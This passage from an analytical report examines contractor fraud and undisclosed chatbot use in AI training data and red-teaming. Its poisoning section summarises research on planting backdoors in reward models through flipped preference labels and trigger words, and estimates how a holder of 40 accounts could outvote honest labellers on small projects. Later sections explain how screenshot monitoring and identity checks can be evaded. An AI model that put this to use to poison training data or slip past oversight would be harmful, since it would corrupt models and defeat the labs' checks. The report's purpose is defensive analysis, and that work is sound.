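The mathematical guarantee is narrower than these results might suggest, because it requires the share of bad labels to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. If 10% of a vendor's contractors always use chatbots, the share stays at roughly 10% however much data the lab buys. R3M might still help in that case, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will recover the true rewards.

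A shared bias is also hard for this method to recognise. R3M detects labels that don't fit the general pattern, but if enough contractors use the same chatbot, its preferences become part of that pattern. The reward model can then fit their labels by scoring longer answers higher, without R3M correcting any of them. In the worst case, R3M will treat the honest labels as the outliers.

Researchers have mostly tested newer methods on artificial errors too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) compares a method called SelectiveRM with 14 others on three public datasets. The researchers assumed that the original labels were nearly clean and flipped some of them to create noise. This is a fair test of resistance to mistaken labels, but it doesn't reproduce the labels of contractors who all rely on the same few chatbots.

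More complex ways of combining judges' votes haven't solved the problem either. Kohli tested methods that give more weight to reliable judges. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Hossain and colleagues built a system that uses trusted examples to select the best voting rule, and it selected a simple majority on each of eight new datasets.

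### Removing inconsistent annotators

Another approach is to remove unreliable people before training. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. The researchers measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to that person's ratings in general. They then simulated panels of five annotators, as a lab might use, and took the majority view on whether each request was harmful.

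Removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The remaining annotators were stricter, with average ratings about 13 points higher than those of the people removed. The filter therefore reduced noise but also changed whose standards the model would learn. Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim the new verdicts were better, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

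Inconsistency is not proof of fraud. In a second dataset, the typical annotator gave clearly different scores to more than half of the near-identical exchanges they rated. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, most likely because they had no real opinion about it. In PluriHarms, annotators didn't divide into reliable and unreliable groups, and demographic and psychological traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent.

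Consistency within a theme can be a misleading measure. Two requests about privacy may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a person whose ratings of them vary may be paying attention to that difference. A contractor who sends every task to a strong chatbot with the same instructions could look very consistent. A lab that removed people for inconsistency alone might lose some honest contractors and keep contractors who use AI.

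## Could someone use false accounts to change a model on purpose?

Most people who work on false accounts do it for the money. They need the vendor to accept their answers and have little reason to care what the model learns from them. Someone who wants to change the model may be harder to spot, because they can answer most tasks carefully to keep their accounts open and give false answers only on the few subjects that matter to them. Researchers call it poisoning when someone deliberately inserts false training data to change how a model behaves.

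The contractor who told Cox that they sometimes picked the worst answer said they wanted to sabotage the models, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too. They were probably right. If one contractor in 300 reversed every label, an answer that people prefer 80% of the time would still win 79.8% of its comparisons. The worst answers are also bad in different ways, so choosing them doesn't push the model in any one direction. An attacker with a specific goal and more accounts could have a larger effect.

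### What 40 accounts would add

People sell and rent out verified accounts, and someone who collects them can supply many judgements that seem to come from different people. Suppose an attacker controls 40 accounts and each does an average amount of work. In a workforce of 10,000 accounts, those 40 would supply 0.4% of the labels. If all 40 got onto the same 300-account project, they would supply 13% of that project's labels.

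Extra accounts also weaken majority voting. When three contractors label each item, an attacker with one account can't outvote two honest people who agree. If the attacker held 40 of the 300 accounts and tasks were assigned at random, they would have at least two of the three votes on nearly 5% of items. With 40 accounts in the workforce of 10,000, that would happen on about one item in 21,000.

The attacker would also have the deciding vote whenever the other two contractors disagreed. If honest contractors disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, as InstructGPT's did, the attacker would decide roughly another 8% of items in the smaller project this way. Majority voting therefore protects a model better against plainly dangerous answers than against a slant on close questions.

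Forty accounts working eight hours a week each would need 320 hours of labour a week, or eight full-time people, unless the attacker used a chatbot. But the vendor would pay the accounts for that work. At $20 an hour they would earn $6,400 a week, which might cover much of the cost of the attack. Mugo, the Kenyan account manager, said that 40 of his accounts were blocked. If that is true, one person can collect that many accounts, but a vendor can also find them.

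### Early experiments

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest contractor who writes prompts and compares the answers. They used about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had marked the less harmful of two answers. In a small share of these, they added a secret trigger word to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one. They were trying to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Anyone who knew the word could then get harmful answers from a model that otherwise behaved safely.

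Poisoning 212 of the comparisons, or 0.5%, was enough to lower the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 42.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a routine test would have found nothing wrong.

The chatbot trained with that reward model was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were false. One reason is that contractors don't write or label the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. An attack limited to the topic of murder succeeded with 3% false comparisons, but the backdoor had little effect on other topics.

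If 300 contractors shared a dataset of this size, the 40 accounts would label about 5,700 comparisons. The attacker could then supply 2,100 false labels and still answer honestly more than 60% of the time. With 10,000 contractors, the 40 accounts would label 170 comparisons, fewer than the 212 that corrupted the reward model.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, considered an attacker who can reverse labels but not edit prompts, which they thought more realistic than one who can edit prompts. The attacker's goal was to make a chatbot's answers longer, since companies often charge by length. When the researchers searched the whole dataset for the most useful labels to reverse and reversed 5% of the labels, the poisoned chatbot gave longer answers than the clean one on 73% of prompts.

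When they instead chose at random from comparisons in which the shorter answer had won, the figure was 57%. That is a weak effect, because two chatbots with the same average answer length would each give the longer answer about half the time. It is also closer to what a contractor could achieve, since contractors can't search the whole dataset.

Later attacks needed fewer false labels. *SAFER* (2025) cites one that planted backdoors by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data used for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the reward model. Another attack manipulated reward models by reversing 0.3% of labels.

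### Does the share matter, or the number?

Rando and Tramèr always used a dataset of the same size, so their percentages don't show whether adding honest labels would dilute false ones. Changing their chatbot may have required 5% of the labels to be false, or about 2,100 false labels regardless of how many honest ones there were. The difference matters to a lab with a very large dataset, where 5% would be far more than 2,100 labels.

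Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied the question mathematically for a simplified form of DPO. To steer the model exactly to a chosen target, an attacker must reverse at least this many labels:

‖g‖ / (2β)

Here, ‖g‖ measures how strongly the original training data would pull the model away from the attacker's target. Reversing one label can offset at most 2β of that pull, where β (beta) is a training setting. Doubling the amount of honest data of the same kind roughly doubles the pull, and so roughly doubles the minimum number of labels the attacker must reverse. The share of labels reversed therefore matters for an attack of this kind.

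Yang and colleagues also found conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed. An attack is harder when each comparison has little influence and different comparisons push the model in different directions. Their experiments were small, reversing the labels on 7 of 50 comparisons in one case and 10 of 401 in another.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, considered an attacker who adds new comparisons to a dataset. The number of comparisons they proved sufficient grows with the amount of existing data, although fewer might also work.

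An attacker who knew the whole dataset could reverse fewer labels. Many comparisons have much the same effect on a reward model, so reversing a few well-chosen labels can replace reversing many others. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, used this to modify Wang and colleagues' attack. The modified attack needed 20–30% fewer reversals on a dataset of about 161,000 comparisons and 8–13% fewer on one of about 74,000, but no fewer on one with under 4,000. It was sometimes weaker. On the largest dataset, it made one model's answers 27% longer, compared with 55% for the original attack.

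Other experiments suggest that the number of false examples matters more than their share. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) taught a small model false financial news using only prompts and votes on its replies, as an ordinary chatbot user could. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false claim in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% before the attack.

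The false claims rarely carried over to open-ended answers. In one test, even with half of 10,000 training examples poisoned, the model gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach. With 200 of 2,000 examples poisoned, the model wrote the insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, poisoned the text used in the first stage of training. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they trained models on example answers, which are closer to contractors' demonstrations. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the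 attack's success.

The attacker's goal may explain why the results differ. Honest labels often show whether people prefer longer answers, so they counteract an attacker who favours length. Few of them involve a secret trigger or an invented news story, so they do little to counteract false labels about those. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own results. If that explanation is right, a large workforce protects a model well against a general slant but poorly against a narrow one. The 40 accounts are only 0.4% of a workforce of 10,000, but at 50 labels each they could supply 2,000 false labels.

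### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even make an attack work better. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and the answer gave a 19th-century name that is no longer used. Afterwards, the model rarely sounded old-fashioned on other subjects, doing so in 8% of its answers to Michael.

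The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which users with other names asked the same questions and got bird names still in use today. The model trained on both sets answered Michael like someone from the 19th century 72% of the time, but rarely answered anyone else that way. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on the first set links the old-fashioned names to the task of naming birds, and that the added examples lead it to link them to Michael instead.

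The same thing happened with more worrying behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating, each with an instruction saying it was acceptable to care only about passing the grading script. When they mixed in clean examples without that instruction, the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to prompts with the instruction rose from 7% to 16%. The model's behaviour under an ordinary instruction didn't change.

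A lab that trains a test model on only one contractor's submissions could therefore miss a backdoor that appears when a model is trained on everyone's. Reviewers would also struggle to spot the bird names, because each answer is a real old name and looks harmless. But these were small models trained on example answers, so it is unclear whether preference labels can produce the same effect.

### What a contractor could do

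Most of these attacks give the attacker more control than a contractor would have.

| What the attack needs | Who assumes it | Would ordinary contractor accounts provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the prompts | Rando and Tramèr; Hillel and colleagues | Only on projects where contractors write their own |
| Control over the example answers | Souly and colleagues; Clarke and colleagues | Yes for demonstrations, no for preference labels |
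| Free choice of which labels to reverse | Wang and colleagues; Kusaka and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | No, contractors can only label the tasks they receive |
| Detailed knowledge of the dataset and training method | Nika and colleagues; Kusaka and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | No, unless someone leaks it |
| One label per item | Rando and Tramèr | On some projects |
| The same prompts in both stages of training | Rando and Tramèr | The lab decides, and a contractor is unlikely to know |

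Some attacks on preference data also involve changing the answers. *PoisonBench* (2024), a test of how vulnerable models are to poisoning, includes an attack that makes a model mention Tesla by altering the data so that the preferred answers mention it. A contractor who only chooses between two answers from the lab's model can't alter them, and would have to wait for a pair in which one answer already mentions Tesla.

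The lab's own choices also affect how well an attack works. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that poisoned preferences are difficult to detect, but an attack is less effective if the lab trains the reward model and the chatbot on different data. Collecting several labels per item helps if the lab takes a majority vote, but helps less if it trains on every label. In simulations by Kusaka and colleagues, the attacker needed to falsify about the same share of labels regardless of how many each item had.

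The most plausible attack through contractor accounts would therefore target a small project with few checks, where contractors write their own prompts and only one person labels each item. Its goal would probably be narrow, such as a backdoor or a slant on one subject, because forty accounts have little chance of changing a large model's general behaviour. The more precise attacks would require an insider at the vendor or the lab, or a leak of the training data.

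### Has anyone done it?

No one has publicly documented an organised attempt to poison a model through its feedback workers. The contractor who spoke to Cox was acting alone. North Korea's IT worker schemes show that a state can put many people to work under false names, but the schemes' known purpose is to earn money.

Souly and colleagues write that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply training data, but that researchers have studied this less than the poisoning of public web pages. Souly's team did not test whether the backdoors they created would survive all the later training that a commercial model receives. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

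The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, and a lab that found one might not announce it. But publishing web pages for labs to collect may be an easier way to poison a model, because it doesn't require passing an identity check or finding 40 accounts.

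## Does the problem also affect red-teaming?

Yes, but some red-teaming results are much more exposed to it than others. When a contractor finds an attack that makes a model behave harmfully, the lab can check that it works by running it again, even if the contractor used a rented account or had a chatbot write the attack. The lab may need several tries, because models don't always give the same answer twice.

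The lab can't check a failed search this way. A contractor who tried for ten hours and one who gave up after ten minutes can both truthfully report that they found nothing. Suppose a model has a weakness that each tester has a 10% chance of finding. If 20 people look for it independently, there is a 12% chance that they all miss it. If five people run those 20 accounts and try the same ideas on each, the chance is 59%, but the lab gets the same 20 reports of finding nothing in both cases.

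Identity also matters when the lab relies on a tester's opinion. Rerunning an attack shows what the model will answer, but someone still has to judge how dangerous the answer is, which takes an expert if the subject is technical. The lab's claims about who did the testing are equally vulnerable to identity fraud. In a conference talk, *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations*, Prolific offers labs "over 200,000 verified participants across 45 countries" for work that includes red-teaming. A Kenyan using an Italian account might find real faults in a model, but the lab would be wrong to say that an Italian had tested it.

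### Anthropic's crowdworkers

The best-documented red-teaming by crowdworkers took place before ChatGPT existed. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States, nearly all of them from Mechanical Turk, to provoke its models into harmful answers. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of some 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. The main results held when the researchers repeated their comparisons of different models and adjusted for these prolific workers. But the adjustment can't be used to determine what the other 270 or so people would have found if they had made more attacks.

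A few workers did poor work, writing a template and changing a word or two each time to produce many attacks with little thought. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so working faster paid more. Reusing a template didn't require a false name or a chatbot, but a chatbot would make it harder to spot because it can keep rewording the same idea.

Anthropic's own staff also attacked the models informally and found successful types of attack that didn't appear in the crowd's data. No worker tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, either. If Anthropic had relied on the crowd alone, it could have concluded from nearly 39,000 attempts that these weaknesses didn't exist.

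Judging the attacks was difficult too. Some asked about weapons or illegal drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether the workers had the expertise to tell if the answers were dangerous. Three reviewers also reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated how successful each attack was. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.32 when they included the attacker's own rating, and at best 0.55, when they reduced the three reviewers' ratings to yes or no. When honest people disagree this much, ratings from someone who lied about their expertise won't stand out.

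The workers also supplied preference labels for a reward model by picking the more harmful of two replies at each turn. A careless red-teamer could therefore miss weaknesses and also damage the training data, and rerunning the successful attacks wouldn't reveal the damage.

### Contests and bug bounties

There is little direct evidence of fraud among paid red-teamers, and no one has published a count of false identities, duplicate accounts or undisclosed AI use in this work. However, public contests publish their rules and prizes, which show what the organisers worry about and what a cheat could gain.

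Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* offered $171,800 in 2025 to people who could make AI agents misbehave. Its sponsors included the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rules allowed participants to register only once and required them to write their attacks by hand. Each user could score once for a given misbehaviour on a given model, and the first 50 newcomers to succeed won $100 each. Someone with ten accounts could have scored ten times with one attack and won up to $1,000 in newcomer prizes. Participants therefore had a motive to cheat, though this doesn't show that anyone did.

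If someone had done so, the attack would still have been real. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses the contest, describes a judging process coordinated by the British and American government institutes. Who the participants were therefore affects the count of separate people who looked for weaknesses, but not the weaknesses the contest found.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later contest on the same platform, in which 464 participants made 67,634 submissions and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the text. This method catches exact copies but misses an attack with one character changed, so the 13% success rate could still reflect many near-copies. It also can't tell whether two accounts belong to the same person.

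Labs now use such contests as evidence about safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, describes a contest that had run six times by August 2026 and a three-week public bug bounty, which pays people for each weakness they report. People who are paid for success, rather than by the hour, earn nothing by pretending to search. But if few attacks succeed, the lab still needs to know how many skilled people tried, and for how long.

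Whether using AI in these contests is cheating depends on the rules. Gray Swan's *proving ground* lets participants use AI tools to help write attacks, as long as they submit each one by hand. But the 2025 challenge required handmade attacks, and Gray Swan's general rules prohibit automated tools for generating them. Allowing AI makes sense if the aim is to find weaknesses, since real attackers can use it too.

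The evidence of rule-breaking is better in capture-the-flag contests, where teams solve computer security puzzles. One online event, RitzSec, allowed limited AI help but prohibited solutions produced entirely by AI. Its organisers banned about a hundred teams afterwards, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026). Another contest, LakeCTF, banned AI but admitted in *The no-LLM policy* that it couldn't fully enforce the ban on players' own computers. Its answer to the question of how it would do so was "We won't." These contests exist to compare people's skills, so an AI solution defeats their purpose in a way that an AI-written attack on a model doesn't.

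### When the group without AI uses it anyway

Labs also want to know whether a model would help an amateur do something dangerous. To find out, researchers give one group of people access to AI and another group only the ordinary internet, set both the same task, and compare the results. The difference is called uplift. If people in the second group secretly use AI, the two groups become more alike and the measured uplift shrinks:

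measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

Here c is the share of the second group that uses AI, assuming AI helps them as much as it helps the first group. Suppose 20% of people can complete a task without AI and 50% can with it, a true uplift of 30 percentage points. If a quarter of the group without AI uses it anyway, that group's success rate rises to 27.5% and the measured uplift falls to 22.5 points. The researchers would also need about 1.8 times as many participants to detect the smaller difference just as reliably.

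Secret AI use in a trial's comparison group could change a decision about releasing a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial in which 527 non-experts planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the scoring scale. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly used AI, a true improvement of 12% would be measured as 9%, below the threshold. The trial found material uplift only for radiological attacks, and Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model. The paper gives no figure for secret AI use in the comparison group, so the findings of no material uplift in the other three areas are harder to assess.

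This trial also had an unusual identity problem, because experts could pose as amateurs. An expert in the group without AI would reduce the measured uplift, and one in the group with AI could inflate it. The researchers set upper limits on education and experience, and manually vetted more than 2,000 registrants.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 specialists about randomized trials of AI, one of whom expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials. A patient who doesn't receive an experimental drug probably can't get it elsewhere, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise lists unsanctioned AI use among the threats to a trial's validity.

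A few trials have reported how often people in the comparison group used AI anyway. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The researchers gave the comparison group laptops and blocked AI tools on both the laptops and the network. In an exit survey, 4 of the group's 76 members admitted using AI occasionally, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. That is at most about 1% of the group's sessions, and excluding these four people changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it.

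Cheating is probably not why this trial found no significant benefit on its main measure. Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence of tasks, so the small difference favoured the group without AI. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit even if everyone had followed the rules.

Recordings provide stronger evidence than surveys. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found AI use in 3 of 54 screen recordings of programming tasks where the rules prohibited it. That is about 6%, but with so few recordings the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 15%. In another software trial, *Echoes of AI* (2025), one participant in the group without AI admitted using it, and the researchers moved that person's result to the AI group. Moving or removing such participants can also bias the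 results, because people who cheat may be more ambitious than the rest, or struggling more.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The researchers, mostly from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, logged AI use on their own platform but couldn't rule out that people used chatbots elsewhere. If the 4.16 is a simple ratio of averages and a tenth of the comparison group's work secretly involved AI, the true figure would be about 6.4. Such cheating would strengthen the study's conclusion that AI helps novices a lot. Cheating matters more in a study that finds little or no benefit, because a lab may take that result as evidence that its model is safe.

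Most participants doing the written tasks in that trial were staff working on site for hourly pay with no performance bonus, so they had little reason to cheat. But the lack of a bonus can make a trial less realistic. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that real attackers may be highly motivated, so a realistic trial should reward good results, but bonuses can also tempt the comparison group to use AI after hours. They recommend monitoring participants' devices and reporting any violations. The specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants could admit to cheating without losing pay or facing any other penalty. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further, arguing that researchers need to watch participants directly while they work.

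### Access to unreleased models

An impostor in ordinary feedback work can spoil the data, and one in red-teaming may also see things the lab wants to keep from the public. Amazon's participants used a model before its release, and the models in Hong and colleagues' trial had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who rents an account on such a project gets the same access as the person the vendor approved, but may never have signed a confidentiality agreement.

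Organisers take some precautions. Gupta and colleagues gave the model a false name, FarSite, so that participants wouldn't know who had made it. In its 2025 challenge, Gray Swan also hid the models' names, threatened to disqualify anyone who tried to identify them, and required participants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest. A false name hides the developer's identity, but it doesn't stop an impostor from using the model or copying its answers. Organisers also can't easily enforce secrecy against someone whose real name they don't know.

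Undisclosed AI use can leak information even when the contractor is who they claim to be. A red-teamer who pastes an unreleased model's answer into an outside chatbot sends it to another company, possibly a competitor of the lab. If the answer contains hazardous instructions, another copy of them now exists outside the lab's control.

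## What checks do vendors and labs make?

Vendors check a contractor's identity, skills and location, mostly before any paid work begins. After that, they look for AI use and suspicious connections, but few of their checks confirm who is doing the work. A verified contractor can therefore hand their account to someone else without failing most of the checks.

Much of the evidence comes from the vendors' own rules and help pages, which don't show how often anyone enforces the rules. Leaked documents and workers' accounts give some idea of what happens in practice.

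| Check | Main target | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Duplicate accounts | Numbers that real people lend | Mercor's promise; reporters' test of Outlier |
| Identity document and selfie | Impersonation | An owner who passes, then hands over the account | Mercor's and Outlier's promises; reporters' test of Outlier |
| AI-run interview | False claims of skill | Hidden help; anyone who takes over later | Mercor's promise; a worker's account |
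| Skills test | False claims of skill | A chatbot or a friend who takes the test | Outlier's rules |
| Background check | Past fraud or misconduct | Anyone who takes over later | Mercor's promise; a worker's account |
| Location check | False locations | Connections through a home in the right country | Mercor's and Outlier's promises; account traders' claims |
| Screenshots | Undisclosed AI use, idle time | A chatbot on a second device; who is typing | Mercor's promise; a worker's account of Outlier |
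| Review by other contractors | Undisclosed AI use | Fixed-choice responses; careful users | Leaked instructions; workers' accounts |

### Signing up

Applicants to Mercor give their legal name, email address and work authorisation, and verify a phone number. According to Mercor's *Create Account*, the number must come from a mobile carrier, not an internet service such as Google Voice, and each person may have only one account. Someone who wanted 40 accounts would therefore need 40 mobile numbers. This is only a small obstacle for someone like Felix, who looks for a real resident to lend a number for each account.

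Tax and payment details link the earnings to a legal person. This is an obstacle for someone who has bought an account, because the pay may still go to the seller. CrowdGen, another platform whose accounts AlgorithmWatch found on sale, bans selling, leasing and buying payment accounts as well as worker accounts, presumably because people trade both. Payment details don't hinder rentals, since the owner collects the pay.

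### The identity check

Mercor uses an outside company, Persona, to check identities. The applicant uses her phone to photograph a passport or other government document and record a short video of her face as she turns left and right. Persona rejects a photo of a document on a screen, according to Mercor's *ID Verification*. These checks should stop most people who have only a copy of someone else's passport, but they won't stop the passport's owner from making the video himself and then handing over the account.

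Several other vendors use Persona, so a weakness in its check could affect them all. Alignerr's contractors submit a document and a recent selfie, according to Elle's *Persona Identity Verification*. OneForma's *Identity Verification* describes much the same procedure for workers who must verify their identity.

Vendors differ in how often they repeat identity checks. Mindrift checks once, and a verified person can then work on any project "without repeated checks", according to its *Let's get real*. Handshake AI's *Identity Verification* also describes a one-time requirement, but the company reserves the right to ask for periodic re-verification in its *Identity verification and account authenticity*. Mercor now repeats the check in most cases when a contractor accepts a new offer. An earlier version of its guide, *Complete ID Verification*, said most people would do it only once.

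Repeated checks are a bigger problem for someone who has bought an account than for someone who rents one. The buyer may be unable to reach the seller when Mercor next asks to see the seller's face, while the renter can ask the owner, who has a financial reason to spend a few minutes making a video. Neither has to pass the check again until the next offer, and a project can last for months.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor, but its *Working Location Policy* (2024) says only that people on generative AI projects "may be required" to show a government document. Outlier may have tightened its rules since then. EBIT, which runs a help desk for people who work on Outlier, says the platform requires identity checks because people have used VPNs to misuse accounts.

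### The interview and the background check

Mercor's interviewer is an AI that asks questions about the job, transcribes the answers and scores them. Most interviews last about 20 minutes. Candidates must keep their whole face in view, and some have to share their entire screen. They can retake an interview up to three times, and the result carries over to other applications that require the same interview. They can't ask for a human interviewer, according to Mercor's *AI Interview*.

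An interview is one of the few checks aimed at false expertise, because it tests whether the person on camera can talk about the subject. A candidate could still read answers from a second screen, and Mercor has advertised for people to look for this. The job described in hackajob's *QA Analyst* includes watching recorded interviews from start to finish for odd eye movements, strange timing and answers that sound like AI, which the advert calls the most difficult part of the job. When an automated system has flagged a profile, analysts also compare the candidate's claims about education and employment with sources such as LinkedIn. A match there is weak evidence, because an impostor can write a false LinkedIn page.

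Mercor's background check can cover criminal records, sanctions lists and lawsuits that suggest a pattern of fraud. For finance and legal jobs, Mercor may also search professional disciplinary databases. A clear result lasts five years, according to Mercor's *Background Check*. The account could change hands many times in that period.

Mercor's process for verifying degrees is less clear. Its identity guide describes a background check that covers employment and education history, but the searches it lists in detail are for crime, misconduct and sanctions. Handshake AI says it may confirm qualifications before certain projects, but doesn't explain how.

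Outlier requires contributors to pass any qualification tests that a project sets. A test measures the skill itself, whatever degree the person claims. But if the person takes it at home without supervision, a better qualified friend or a chatbot can help, and someone who rents an account benefits from any test its owner passed.

### Where the contractor connects from

Outlier assigns each contributor a "Primary Country" and may pause the account if someone tries to work from anywhere else. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* also forbid using a VPN to hide a location unless an administrator asks for one. Mercor began blocking all sign-ins through VPNs, proxies and similar services on 17 July 2026 and grants no individual exceptions, according to its *Account Security and Conduct*.

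Commercial VPNs are easy to spot because their internet addresses are well known. Account traders prefer residential proxies, which route the connection through an ordinary home. Victor, the Kenyan who claimed to work on a Canadian account, told AlgorithmWatch that a proxy was "stronger and safer" than a VPN. Mercor requires a normal residential or mobile connection, which a residential proxy imitates. Mercor also bans these proxies, but it can enforce the ban only if it can detect them.

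The block also affects honest workers. Apple's Private Relay, a privacy feature that is on by default for many subscribers, can trigger it, as can some antivirus software. Mercor may pause the contract of someone who has signed in with such a tool on, but many can restore their contract by switching the tool off and running a network check. This is much easier than the process Mercor describes for people it suspects of using AI.

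### Watching the work

While a Mercor contractor's timer is running, a program called Insightful records the hours, takes a few screenshots an hour and collects signs of activity. Outlier used a similar tool, Hubstaff, which took screenshots at random intervals, according to extracts that Infrapink posted from New Scientist's report. Bob searched the Hubstaff screenshots for signs of AI use.

Suppose a program takes six screenshots an hour at random, and a contractor has a chatbot on screen for 30 seconds of each hour. The chance that at least one screenshot shows the chatbot is about 5% in one hour, but 87% over a 40-hour week. Somebody then has to notice it among 240 pictures. A chatbot used on a phone won't appear in any of them.

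Screenshots do little to expose a rented account, because the work on the screen looks the same whoever is doing it. But a vendor might detect one from a change in typing rhythm or working hours, or by finding that one computer is running several accounts.

Outlier may do something similar. AlgorithmWatch asked whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. The company didn't answer directly, but said it had a layered system that included "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection", and that it promptly investigated suspicious accounts and deactivated them as necessary. It didn't say what the signals were or how many accounts it had caught with them. This system could be how Outlier found the 40 accounts that Mugo said it had blocked. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that the company had started banning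 far more people.

### Which uses of AI are forbidden?

Mercor says its contracts ban using language models to complete projects, but its public *LLM Usage Policy* allows some use. Contractors may have ChatGPT correct their grammar and lightly adjust their phrasing, provided the ideas and structure are their own. They may not use it to judge a model's answers, write the reasons for a judgement or predict what a piece of code will do. The ban and the policy are consistent if "complete" means doing the substance of the task.

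Other rules are stricter. Reviewers on OpenAI projects may not even use Grammarly, so a contractor who moves between projects could lose a job for something the previous project allowed. Mindrift bans AI unless a task explicitly permits it, and threatens to cancel payments and permanently ban people who break the rule. Outlier's guidelines prohibit help from other people, bots or any "third-party materials or tools" unless an administrator requires them. Read literally, this would stop a contractor from opening a dictionary. Many honest people presumably break a rule that broad, so breaking it is weak evidence of dishonesty.

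### Reviewers who may not explain themselves

Leaked instructions for people who review contractors' work on OpenAI projects, quoted by Cox, forbid the use of GPTZero or any similar AI detector because "they are not reliable". Reviewers should instead "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Scale AI, by contrast, had recommended the detector ZeroGPT to its supervisors on the Bulba programme.

Contractors told Cox that reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and work finished very quickly. Honest work can show any of these signs. An expert may be fast because the question is easy for her, and many people overuse dashes. Requiring several signs together should protect some honest workers, but it also leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement.

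The instructions also forbid reviewers to tell workers why they suspect AI, since people who know the signs can hide them more easily. Alice does this by telling ChatGPT to avoid the usual signs. Secrecy can keep the less obvious signs useful for longer, but workers have other ways to learn them. Reviewers come from the same workforce as the people they check, and Bob used AI himself before he became one. Contractors also discuss suspicious examples on Slack, and the press has now reported the signs. The rule is therefore probably least effective against workers who secretly use AI, because they have a reason to look for the signs.

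Those workers suffer most of the harm. A contractor who hears only that her work lacks "authenticity", the word in the termination letter that Cox saw, doesn't know whether to explain her speed, her punctuation or a phrase she repeated, or how to avoid the same mistake next time. If the reviewer didn't record any reasons, a manager who hears her complaint has little to examine. A vendor could keep its methods from the worker and still record its reasons so that a second reviewer could examine them and ask her for drafts or an explanation of her answer.

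### Removal and appeal

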